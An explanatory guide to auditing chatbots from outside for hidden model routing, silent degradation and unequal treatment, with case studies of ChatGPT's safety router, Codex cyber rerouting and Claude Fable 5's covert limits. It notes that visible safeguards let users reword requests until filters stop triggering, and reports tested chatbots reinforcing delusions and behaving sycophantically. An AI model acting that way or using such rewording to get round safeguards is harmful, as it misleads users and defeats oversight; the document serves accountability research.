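# Auditing chatbots from outside for undisclosed model routing, moderation and unequal treatment

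## How a chatbot handles a message and what outsiders can see

Auditing a chatbot from outside means finding out how a service treats its users without help from the company that runs it. The auditor sends messages and studies the replies, much as researchers have done with search engines and advertising platforms. A chatbot company can pass a message to a different model than the one named on the screen, change without notice which questions the chatbot refuses, or deliberately weaken an answer while leaving it looking normal. It can do any of this to some accounts and not to others.

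Many consumers pay for a particular model, and if the company substitutes a cheaper one, they get a worse product at the same price. Researchers publish results about a named model, and anyone who repeats the work has to assume that the name still refers to the same model. The consequences are probably most serious for safety testing, because testers often reach models through the channel built for developers, while the public uses a website or phone app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, put identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both channels and found lower average accuracy in the apps. A reassuring safety test may therefore describe a system that the public doesn't use.

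Undisclosed routing, moderation and unequal treatment are possible because a chatbot is more than its model, the large neural network that produces text. The served system is everything that produces an answer: account settings, classifiers, a router, hidden instructions, the model itself, tools and output filters. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that most audits examine either the bare model alone or the finished product from the outside, and so overlook the parts in between. Most of the hidden practices can enter through those parts.

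### The path of one message

Suppose a student asks a chatbot how a flu virus gets into a cell. The model that answers can depend on the student's account. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page current in December 2026, people on the Free and Go plans get GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in its family, while most paying users can choose stronger ones. ChatGPT may also switch to another model when someone reaches a usage limit. OpenAI discloses these differences, so an auditor who finds them by comparing a free account with a paid one has not found undisclosed routing.

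The company may also have guessed things about the student. OpenAI estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from the account's age, the hours when its owner is active, patterns of use and the owner's stated age. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the estimate can change over time, and an adult's account can be moved into the version for teenagers. OpenAI tells the user when that happens. But a company could make similar guesses and act on them without telling users, so that two people who sent the same question at the same moment would be treated differently because of what the company had guessed about them.

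The message then goes to the input classifier, a program that separates messages that may pass from those that need special handling. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, runs such classifiers on every request to its recent models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that they check everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, so the classifier could flag the student's harmless question because of a document attached an hour earlier. Anthropic also says there that it uses "a range of account trust signals" to refine the safeguards, which is a second way accounts could come to be treated differently. The classifier is also a natural place to make policy changes. When Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier for its model Fable 5, it flagged far fewer innocent biology questions. A question about viruses could then go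 to a different model than before, even though neither model had changed.

The router decides which model answers a given message. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, its router chose based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request such as "think hard about this", according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI kept training the router on live signals, including when users switched models by hand, so its choices could change without any announcement. A fallback hands a flagged message to another, usually less capable, model. Substitution means that the company serves another model, or an altered version of the right one, under the advertised name. One common alteration is quantization, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to make it cheaper to run.

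The served system usually puts hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, before the user's question when it sends the question to the chosen model. Claude's apps do this at the start of every conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* publishes one version of the core text for current models, which the company uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use different text. Adding a sentence to the system prompt can, overnight, change what the chatbot refuses or make its answers on some topic vaguer. If the company does this to weaken answers deliberately, with no refusal, no visible switch of model and no notice, it is called silent degradation. A company can also do this at the model stage, by allowing less computation for reasoning, or at the tool stage, by withholding a web search that would have helped.

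The model writes its answer, perhaps after using tools. An output filter may then block the text or cut it short. The app formats and displays what remains, sometimes with a label naming the model. The label is the company's own account of which model answered, and one label can cover more than one model. In the ChatGPT menu, for example, choosing "GPT-6" selects GPT-6 Sol at most thinking levels and GPT-6 Astra at the highest.

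Real systems are messier than this sequence. Search results go back through the classifiers, one component's output changes what another does, and companies arrange the steps differently. Neumann and Singh borrow the image of a blended soup, in which a taster can tell that something is off but can't identify the ingredient. Wang and colleagues divided the route into nine layers. They could hold some steady, such as the wording of the prompt and the subscription plan, but they could not rule out that a company had quietly assigned their accounts to an experiment. They could not observe two layers at all: the machinery that schedules and runs requests, and the exact version of the model.

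### Undisclosed, or disclosed but not shown

People call all of these practices "hidden", but an auditor should distinguish two kinds. Some are undisclosed, meaning the company has published nothing about them. The company has disclosed others in general terms, in a help page or a technical document, but the user sees no sign of them when they happen.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a help page from June 2026 that OpenAI has since replaced, describes a mild case of general disclosure. The Instant setting could pass a question to the slower Thinking model, and a short stretch of reasoning did not always leave a visible trace. The safeguard in Fable 5 is a more serious case. Fortune (2026) reported that it weakened some answers invisibly, even though Anthropic had described it in the model's technical documentation. An intermediate case dates from September 2025, when OpenAI's head of ChatGPT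 said that the app would switch models on sensitive topics and would name the active model if the user asked. Willison (2025) reproduced the statement.

Some chatbots do show users which model answered. Anthropic's apps now display a notice after falling back to another model and label the response with the model that wrote it. In Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers, users who let the software choose the model can hover over a response to see which one it picked, according to GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026).

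An auditor's job depends on whether the company has disclosed the practice. If the company has admitted it in general terms, the auditor only needs to find out how often it happens, on which messages and to whom. If the practice is undisclosed, the auditor has to prove that it exists, and the company is free to deny it.

### Two channels and three levels of evidence

Developers reach a model through the API, a programming interface that lets software send messages to the model without the chatbot app that consumers use on the web or a phone. A developer using an API names a model by its identifier, writes the instructions and can often set how random the answers are. Much of what the app adds is absent from the API by default. For example, Anthropic's updates to its apps' system prompt do not apply to its API, and API customers get automatic fallback only if they opt in and configure it,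 according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

A clean experiment is much easier to run through the API than in the app, but its results may not apply to the app. An auditor who wants to know what consumers get has to test the app. Even the API doesn't expose the model alone, because the company still runs classifiers and chooses which machines to use.

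How much an auditor can prove depends on what the chatbot returns with each answer. App users usually have the lowest level of access, where they see only text. At this level, an auditor can record the answer, the time and any label on the screen, and can count refusals or compare wording over many repetitions.

Some APIs return metadata along with the text. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes a field named system_fingerprint that OpenAI provides so developers can track changes on its side that might alter their results. Anthropic marks an API response when a fallback produced it. This metadata is useful, but the company writes it, so an auditor who suspects the company cannot rely on it alone. Some APIs also report log probabilities, which are stronger evidence. A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and computes a probability for every token that could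 come next. Log probabilities are the logarithms of these probabilities. Suppose one model gives a certain word a probability of 30 percent and a closely related model gives it 35 percent. Someone with only the text would have to repeat the prompt several hundred times to tell the models apart with any confidence, whereas log probabilities can show the difference in a single response.

Auditors are in the best position when they have a copy of the model. Some companies publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, and anyone with suitable hardware can run these open-weight models locally. The copy serves as a reference, a source of answers that the auditor trusts to come from the claimed model. *DiFR* (2025) develops this approach for checking providers' answers against a local re-run. The approach doesn't work for a closed model, whose weights only the company holds.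 Neumann and Singh also point out that the software around an open-weight model can still be opaque.

### Why identical prompts get different answers

Anyone who asks a chatbot the same question twice will probably get two different answers, which is not a sign of rerouting. The main reason is that the system is designed to draw each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. At temperature zero, it should always pick the most probable one.

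Even at temperature zero, answers vary because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A model performs a huge number of additions for each token. For efficiency, servers process many users' messages together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of those additions. The same prompt can therefore get a different answer depending on how many other people are using the service. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies changes in batch size as the primary reason answers vary at temperature zero, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) makes the same point about which batch a request is placed in.

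Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured the effect by asking an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Each token depends on those before it, so a tiny numerical difference that changes one token can change the rest of the answer. When the researchers replaced the code with a version whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

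*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites evidence that, besides batching, the number and type of processors and the precision of the arithmetic also change outputs at temperature zero. *DiFR* adds that in mixture-of-experts models, where only some parts of the network work on each token, the choice of parts can depend on what else is in the batch, so an auditor with a perfect local copy of the model should still expect mismatches with an honest provider.

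### Telling a real difference from chance

A single answer proves little, so auditors collect many and ask whether the pattern differs by more than chance would explain. In an invented example, an auditor has a probe, which is a prompt sent to measure the system rather than to learn the answer. The auditor knows from long experience with a reference that the claimed model begins its answer to this probe with "Sure" exactly half the time. The auditor sends the probe to the app 20 times, in separate conversations, and 15 of the answers begin with "Sure".

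The null hypothesis is the explanation the auditor tries to rule out, in this case that the app also begins with "Sure" half the time and the excess is luck. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. Here the chance of 15 or more in 20 is about 2 percent, the same as for 15 or more heads in 20 flips of a fair coin. People often misread this as a 2 percent chance that the claimed model is answering. A low p-value also does not identify the cause, since a new line in the system prompt could produce 15 out of 20 as easily as a new model could.

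If the auditor decides beforehand to report a difference at 15 or more, about 2 percent of tests will raise an alarm when nothing differs, which is a false positive. Power is the probability that the test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. Suppose another model answers every message and begins with "Sure" 70 percent of the time. With 20 probes, the test would detect this only about 42 percent of the time, so the lack of an alarm would offer almost no reassurance. With 100 probes and an alarm at 60 or more, false positives stay near 3 percent and power rises to almost 99 percent.

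If the company reroutes only one message in ten, 52 percent of the app's replies begin with "Sure", and the power of the same 100-probe test falls to about 7 percent. A test that would detect wholesale substitution can therefore have little chance of detecting occasional rerouting.

False positives also accumulate when an auditor runs many tests. Wang and colleagues made 63 comparisons between the API and the app. At the customary 5 percent threshold, about three would have looked significant even if the two channels were identical, so the researchers applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences they reported.

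## Checking notices, logs and documents first

An auditor should begin by reading what the company has published about the chatbot and the data the chatbot sends back with each answer. This takes a few hours and requires no probes. Outsiders uncovered three of the best-known cases this way. In two, users looked at data the company had sent to their own computers, and in the third, someone closely read a 319-page safety document.

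### What to collect and how far to trust it

Companies describe their safeguards in launch posts, help pages and system cards (long documents about a model's abilities and risks, usually published on release day). An auditor can usually believe an admission in any of these, because a company has no obvious reason to falsely tell paying customers that it sends some of their messages to a weaker model. An omission is much weaker evidence that a practice is absent, because no company lists everything its deployed system does.

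Companies also edit these pages, so the auditor should save a dated copy of each one and check it again later. Other people's summaries are a poor substitute because they can mix the company's statements with claims from other sources. *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) warns programmers that ChatGPT subscribers who use up 160 GPT-5.5 messages in three hours move to a "mini" model, with no notice and no change of label. It cites OpenAI's help page for the cap and the fallback, but a third-party site for the missing visual feedback. The auditor would therefore need to check whether a notice appears, which takes one long session with a screen recorder running.

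As with documents, the presence of an on-screen notice is stronger evidence than its absence. A notice that another model answered is almost certainly true, but the company decides when to show one, so a missing notice is only weak evidence that no other model answered.

API responses usually include the name of the model that answered. This can differ from the name in the developer's request, so an auditor needs to save both. According to The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek planned to retire its V4 Pro model and, from 14 September 2026, send every request for it to the smaller V4.1 Flash, at Flash's lower price. DeepSeek announced the change beforehand, but a researcher whose program kept requesting V4 Pro would have been testing Flash from that day on. If the program saved only the name in the request, the results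 would be labelled with the wrong model.

The most revealing records are often those the company never meant customers to read. A chatbot app exchanges far more data with the company's servers than it displays. Anyone can watch this traffic with a web browser's developer tools, and some programs write it to a log file when the user turns on detailed logging. Most of these fields have no public documentation, so an outsider may misread them. A mismatch between the model named in the log and the one on the label is strong evidence of a switch, but an auditor who suspects the company learns little from a match, because the company controls these fields as it does other metadata.

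Asking the chatbot which model it is gives the weakest evidence, because the answer is based only on the model's training or its hidden instructions, and either can be wrong.

### ChatGPT's safety router, September 2025

In early September 2025, OpenAI announced in a blog post that ChatGPT would route some conversations to other models in moments of "acute distress". Later that month, subscribers began to complain that the app was moving them off the model they had chosen. Many had chosen GPT-4o, an older model that some users had grown attached to. The app showed no notice when it switched models.

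On 27 September a user posted evidence on X that some messages were going to a model called gpt-5-chat-safety, which OpenAI had not documented. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that others had confirmed similar results. It also described an apparent second model, gpt-5-a-t-mini, for prompts that might be requests for something illegal.

A day later, a user who goes by Lex published the most detailed account, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025), which examined 48 exchanges in which the user had selected GPT-5. In the app's data, one field showed that an "autoswitcher" was enabled, another showed that it had taken effect, and a third, model_slug, contained the name gpt-5-chat-safety. Lex also compared two similar requests. "Distil that last reply for me" went to GPT-5, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", which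 included the user's name for the chatbot, went to the safety model.

The evidence that Lex called irrefutable is strong on the switching itself but much weaker on what triggers the router. The two requests came from different points in one person's conversations, so earlier messages could explain the difference just as well as the affectionate wording. Lex would have needed to send both versions many times, in fresh conversations, to separate the two explanations.

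Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied for OpenAI on 28 September and confirmed the safety router in the statement that Willison reproduced. He described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers much more than acute distress. He said the router decides message by message and that each switch is temporary. An auditor who checks the model only at the start of a conversation would therefore miss most of the switching. Turley did not mention the model names that users had found. Nield noted in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* that users could not turn the routing off.

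OpenAI had announced a version of the router weeks before, so it was not wholly undisclosed. But users discovered that the company was applying it more widely than the announcement suggested, and without telling them when it did so.

### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, a program that writes and tests software. On 12 February 2026, a week after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a Pro subscriber noticed that Codex had become much slower since the morning and felt different. The subscriber turned on the program's logs and posted a line from them on Hacker News (*Ask HN*, 2026). The record of a completed response contained the model name gpt-5.2-2025-12-11.

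This line is about as good as log evidence gets because it gives an exact time, a response identifier and a dated version of a different model. But it covers only one response, so it can't show how much of the subscriber's work OpenAI had rerouted.

OpenAI had disclosed the practice. Its launch post of 5 February, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), warns that the company may route requests with "elevated cyber risk" to GPT-5.2. OpenAI thought the new model might be capable enough at hacking to need extra safeguards. Companies can edit old posts, so dated independent accounts are useful. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), dated 11 February, one day before the log line appeared, mentioned special handling for queries that OpenAI flagged as a cyber risk.

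The policy was public, but the people it affected saw no sign of it while they worked. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, also called *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user passed on what appears to be a promise from the company to show rerouted users notices throughout Codex, with a link to a program where people doing legitimate security work could verify their identity. The subscriber who had posted the log later wrote that the problem was back even though they had verified their identity.

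Some of the people affected were not doing security work. In a Hacker News thread started by usefulposter, a commenter blamed a bug that had flagged accounts by mistake and wrote that OpenAI appeared to have fixed it, but this is only one user's account. OpenAI's own documents suggest that it would have flagged many innocent users even without a bug. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might affect legitimate developers while it adjusted its classifiers.

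OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports error rates for a two-stage cybersecurity check. A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then judges whether it is harmful or high-risk. OpenAI tested the second stage on difficult examples that experts had labeled. It flagged 77.8 percent of the user prompts it should have flagged, but only 37.1 percent of its flags on prompts were correct, as were only 24.1 percent of its flags on the assistant's responses. OpenAI wrote that it had chosen to accept more false alarms in order to catch more dangerous requests. Because OpenAI chose hard examples, the error rate on ordinary traffic could be quite different.

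By April the rerouting had become easier to see. It appeared in both an on-screen notice and the model field of the logs, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026). Vaughan also cites a user whom OpenAI flagged during routine work on a program's interface. Repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute everything an account sent, so an auditor who asks security questions all morning may see a harmless request about page layout go to the weaker model that afternoon.

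Codex's source code is public and also worth reading. A change titled *Feat: add model reroute notification* added a message containing the requested model, the model that replaced it and the reason for the switch. The only reason listed was high-risk cyber activity, but the programmers noted that they had kept the format general for future uses, including capacity planning. Auditors could therefore check whether OpenAI reroutes messages when its servers are busy, though the note isn't evidence that it does.

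OpenAI has since changed the procedure. Its June 2026 help page describes an additional safety check, during which Codex notifies the user that the answer may take longer. The user can wait or retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. OpenAI promises that Codex will not silently switch models "through this control". An auditor should read that promise literally, because it doesn't cover routing elsewhere. OpenAI also warns that a high volume of risky requests can bring extra checks on everything an account sends, and that activity in Codex may come to affect ChatGPT.

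According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, current in November 2026, an API developer whose traffic looks suspicious can temporarily lose access to the model and receive an error with the code cyber_policy. A researcher who searched API logs only for an unexpected model name would miss this error. Discarding failed requests would also delete the evidence.

### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

In the third case, logs would not have helped. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and said in the system card that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests about frontier AI development, such as designing the infrastructure for training large models. Anthropic soon rewrote the card. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduced the original passage on 10 June and credited Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it.

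Anthropic stated there that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable would not fall back to a different model. It named three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model. Steering vectors are numbers that a company adds to a model's internal calculations to shift its behavior. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra or altered weights and leaves most of the model unchanged. With any of these methods, Fable 5 is still the model that answers, at least in name. An accurate label and model field would both have shown "Fable 5" while the user received a deliberately weakened answer, which is a clear case of silent degradation.

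Some press reports got this wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Fable would default to a less capable model. An auditor who believed that would have looked for traces of a second model, found none and perhaps concluded that the safeguard was off.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. If the affected organizations made up 0.1 percent of customers and each sent an average amount of traffic, roughly 30 percent of their messages would have triggered the safeguard. If they sent ten times the average, about 3 percent would have. For everyone else the rate would have been close to zero. An outsider sampling ordinary traffic would have needed about 10,000 messages for a 95 percent chance of triggering the safeguard at least once,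 and would then have had to recognize the weakened answer. As far as the public record shows, people learned of the safeguard only because Anthropic documented it.

Anthropic quickly reversed course, telling reporters on 10 June that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. Willison (2026) reproduced the fuller statement for developers in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. In it, Anthropic said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, and that the API would return a reason when it refused a flagged request.

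In a changelog dated 11 June in the current system card, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it replaced the description of the original safeguard. The section on safeguards no longer contains the three methods or the 0.03 percent estimate, so anyone who wants the original wording needs an older copy. According to that section, besides the notice in the apps, an auditor can now also check the category that the API returns with each refusal and the event that some other Claude interfaces record in the session whenever they fall back.

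### Should safeguards be visible?

In its apology, Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the safeguard. If a safeguard is visible, someone who wants forbidden help can reword a request until the notice stops appearing. To withstand this, the classifier must also catch many similar requests, so it takes longer to build and affects more innocent users. An invisible safeguard gives no such feedback, so the company can target it more narrowly. Anthropic said this had let it release Fable quickly with very few false positives.

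An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) warned that making the limits visible might mean more false positives for users while the company refined its classifiers. According to the rewritten card, Anthropic put robustness and coverage first and would work on precision later.

According to Goldman, critics felt that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. There is a strong practical argument for this, because someone who meets a refusal can appeal or take the work to another company's model, while someone who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may spend days looking for a mistake in their own code, or publish a result that reflects the safeguard more than the model. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in this way. Dean Ball, a former White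 House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage".

Some of the anger was about the restriction itself, which a notice doesn't address. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while restricting others, which he thought would increase the imbalance of power. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether. Anthropic kept it, arguing that its terms already forbid using Claude to build competing models. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, it also argued that foreign adversaries could otherwise use Claude to improve their chips.

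The critics seem to have the stronger argument about concealment. Nobody outside Anthropic could check its claim of very few false positives, because people who received a weakened answer by mistake would not have known to complain. In the Codex case, by contrast, users saw the wrong model name and reported it, and Vaughan notes that OpenAI's staff told them their reports would help tune the classifier. Concealment is most useful against a few determined people who don't know that a safeguard exists. But Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in the system card, and any of these people could have compared Fable's answers with another model's.

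## Designing the test and collecting answers

Most complaints about chatbots are simply that the chatbot has got worse, with no telltale model name from a log to support them. To check such a complaint, an auditor has to decide what "worse" means and then send probes.

### From a complaint to a testable claim

A testable claim specifies the surface, the population of prompts, the outcome, the comparison and the smallest difference that matters. The surface is the exact product under test, including the plan and the selected model. For example, one could claim that ordinary chemistry homework questions are refused at least two percentage points more often on the ChatGPT website, on a paid plan with GPT-6 selected, than through OpenAI's API. This claim may well be false, and the answers could show that, whereas no set of answers could refute the original complaint.

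An audit's result applies only to prompts like the ones the auditor sends, so those prompts should resemble what people really type. If the company itself recommended the questions, it can hardly object to them. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with questions that Amazon had suggested to shoppers or said they were asking.

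Auditors need a scoring rule that two people would apply in the same way, and the right rule depends on the product. Harvey and colleagues point out that refusing to give a direct answer is bad service from a shop assistant but may be good service from a tutor. The choice of measure can also change the result. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive statements to ChatGPT and Gemini through both the apps and the APIs. The share of app answers judged to be moderated was 18 percent when GPT-4o compared the answers in pairs and 82 percent when a classifier read each answer on its own. An auditor who chose between these measures after seeing the results could make moderation look either rare or common.

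It also helps to include prompts on which no difference should appear. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked chatbots to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific claim about ethnic groups, a basic fact of evolution and a long-refuted theory of inheritance. In both channels, every model's average rating was at least 95 for the fact and at most 5 for the refuted theory, so any disagreement about the ethnic claim could not come from a general inability to do the task.

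The auditor should decide what size of difference would matter to users before considering what a test can detect. If the refusal rate rises from 2 to 4 percent, someone who sends 50 harmless messages a month gets, on average, one more refusal a month. Some auditors would call that trivial, but it might be serious if the claim being tested is about medical questions.

### Choosing a reference

The comparison is the hardest part to choose, because every available reference differs from the app in more than one way.

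A local copy of an open-weight model lacks the app's hidden instructions, filters and tools, any of which could explain a difference between its answers and the app's. A local copy is most useful for checking companies that sell API access to such models, because these services add less to the model than apps do.

For closed models, the usual reference is the company's official API, but then the company controls both sides of the comparison. If it weakens the model in both channels at once, the test won't detect the change. The auditor should call the API directly, not through a middleman. Scarso and colleagues began with OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and abandoned it when its scores differed by up to 10 points from those of the companies' own APIs.

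The most natural way to test a claim that an app "got worse" is to compare its current answers with its earlier ones. The auditor then doesn't have to match model names across channels, but someone must have saved suitable answers before anybody complained. The comparison also can't show whether a new model, a new system prompt or a stricter classifier caused a difference, since the company may have changed all of them in between.

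Sending the same prompts from another account on the same app at the same time removes most of the problems caused by differences in date and version. This is the right comparison for claims of unequal treatment. It can't detect a change that the company applied to everyone, and two accounts can differ in ways their owners can't see, such as the company's guess about each user's age.

If resources allow, an auditor should compare the app's answers with both its earlier answers and the API's answers to the same prompts. If refusals rise in the app over a month but stay level through the API, the auditor can rule out a change in grading as the cause, provided that the graders score both sets together. The earlier app answers alone would not be enough to rule this out.

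### How much the app and the API differ

An auditor who compares an app with an API needs to know how large a gap to expect from an honest provider. Wang and colleagues come closest to providing this. Between March and May 2026 they tested seven systems: two ChatGPT models, three Claude models, and Gemini 3 Flash at two settings. Their questions came from nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with agreed scoring. Six cover general abilities such as science, arithmetic and common sense. Because apps are slow to test, they used a version of these six that other researchers had cut from 28,659 questions to the 858 most informative. The other three benchmarks cover social bias, factual knowledge and sycophancy, the tendency to side with whoever is asking. They asked each question five times through each channel.

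The researchers had each browser window open a chat, select the model, load the prompt and wait until all the other windows and the API programs were ready. The software then submitted everything within seconds, so an update at the company would probably affect both channels alike. Each trial used a fresh browser profile with no cookies or history, and the researchers turned off memory, personalization and tools. Gemini had no switch for web search, so they began every Gemini prompt with a request not to search.

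Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API than in the apps, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.6 points. API answers were also more consistent. Test-retest agreement, the probability that two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong, was 96.9 percent through the API and 94.8 percent in the apps.

Results varied widely around these averages. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a sentence refers to, GPT 5.4 Thinking got 94 percent right through the API and only 75 percent in the app. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided sycophancy in 73 percent of cases through the API and 44 percent in the app. On the social-bias questions, however, GPT 5.3 Instant did slightly better in the app. Accuracy differed significantly between the API and the app in 42 of the 63 pairings of a system with a benchmark.

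If the right API settings could reproduce the app, auditors could do most of their work through the API. Wang and colleagues first tried adding system prompts, using texts that had circulated publicly for five of the systems. The prompts brought the API's test-retest agreement close to the app's, but the average absolute gap in accuracy between the API and the app only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. Adding a prompt can also make the API a worse substitute for the app. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, GPT 5.3 Instant scored 91 percent in the app and 88 percent through the plain API, but only 63 percent through the API with the circulated prompt.

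The researchers then varied the API's other settings for four models on two benchmarks. Changing how randomly the model picks its words had no significant effect on accuracy in any of the eight combinations. Changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in one combination, but it was too small to explain the general pattern.

The study's main weakness is that, as the researchers acknowledge, part of the gap may be a difference between models, because they could match model names only as closely as public documentation allowed. They also tested only one plan per company (Enterprise for ChatGPT), so private subscribers might get different results.

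An app that serves exactly the advertised model could still score several points below the API because of its system prompt or some other part of the served system. A gap between the two scores is therefore weak evidence of model substitution, even when it is far too large to be chance.

Benchmark questions usually take a single turn, but people often talk to chatbots for much longer. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT's app and API in long conversations about delusions and conspiracy theories. They took 14 opening messages from an existing test, including one from a sleepless user who reports that the elevators keep stopping at whatever floor they think of. The researchers used each opening to start a 20-turn conversation with ChatGPT-4o and another with ChatGPT-5, and did this in both the app and the API, for a total of 56 conversations.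 Another model, Kimi K2, played the user, and research assistants copied its messages by hand into temporary chats in the app. Two research assistants graded each reply for four harmful behaviors, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as suggesting professional help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

| Average score per turn | API | App |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, harmful behavior | 12.70 | 7.40 |
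| ChatGPT-4o, helpful behavior | 0.29 | 2.39 |
| ChatGPT-5, harmful behavior | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| ChatGPT-5, helpful behavior | 5.05 | 3.22 |

Someone who tested ChatGPT-4o only through the API would have greatly overstated how badly it behaved toward app users. ChatGPT-5 looked slightly more harmful in the app than through the API, but with only 14 conversations in each condition, the difference could easily be due to chance. The human graders agreed only moderately with each other, but the main results held whichever grader the researchers used.

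ChatGPT-4o behaved better in the app than through the API, but another model may have written some of the app replies that Kirgis and colleagues scored as 4o's. This could have happened if they ran the app conversations after OpenAI's safety router came into use there. They saw no indication that the router worked on API requests.

Their results also show the danger of collecting app and API answers at different times. When the developers of the original test ran it through the ChatGPT-5 API in August 2025, harmful behavior outweighed helpful behavior about ten to one on these 14 openings. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed on an API endpoint with the same name. An auditor who compared August's API answers with October's app answers would have found a large difference between the channels, but most of it would have come from the difference in dates.

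The evidence is mixed on whether apps are always more cautious than APIs. If they were, auditors could correct for the difference. In *Dual Standards*, GPT-4o judged 18 percent of app answers to be moderated for both Gemini and ChatGPT, against 9 percent of Gemini's API answers and 13 percent of ChatGPT's. But Lipphardt and colleagues collected only one answer per statement in each channel, and ChatGPT's five-point gap in 100 statements could easily be due to chance. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports that, on psychological questionnaires given to seven models in both channels, the API versions came out less hostile than the apps.

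Scarso and colleagues found gaps between API and web scores in both directions. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast gave the pseudo-scientific claim an average of 75 out of 100 through the API. On the web it answered 0 in 13 of 15 runs and 40 and 42 in the other two. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 15 through the API and 36 on the web. The researchers set the API to temperature zero but could not do the same on the web, so the web answers should vary more. That variation alone is unlikely to explain Grok's drop from a steady 75 to mostly zeros.

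### When testing a copy is acceptable

Because apps are slow to test, some researchers build a copy of the chatbot, usually by giving a model on an API the system prompt they believe the app uses. Harvey and colleagues suggest four questions to ask before relying on a copy. The first is whether the auditor has the resources to test the real chatbot, in which case there is little reason to make a copy. The second is whether the auditor knows which model the chatbot is built on and can access it through an API, and the third is whether the auditor knows the system prompt. Without both, the copy probably won't behave like the original. The fourth is whether the auditor can reproduce the chatbot's other safeguards and tools. If not, the copy may still be useful, but only for behavior that those parts don't affect. For instance, Khan Academy's tutoring chatbot uses a calculator for arithmetic,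 so a copy without one would make mistakes that students never see in the real chatbot.

Harvey and colleagues also recommend checking the copy with a small manual test of the real chatbot. They demonstrated this with Rufus, which they admitted was a poor candidate because Amazon had built it on its own private model. Their copy combined GPT-4o-mini with a system prompt from the internet that they could not verify. On identical prompts, the copy and the real Rufus matched more than 90 percent of the time in whether they expressed uncertainty or asked for clarification. The researchers couldn't compare correctness, because the copy had no access to Amazon's product pages.

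Agreement above 90 percent can arise by chance when the behavior is rare. If two unrelated chatbots each sounded unsure in a random 5 percent of their answers, they would agree about 90 percent of the time. An auditor should therefore also check whether the copy sounds unsure on the same prompts as the original.

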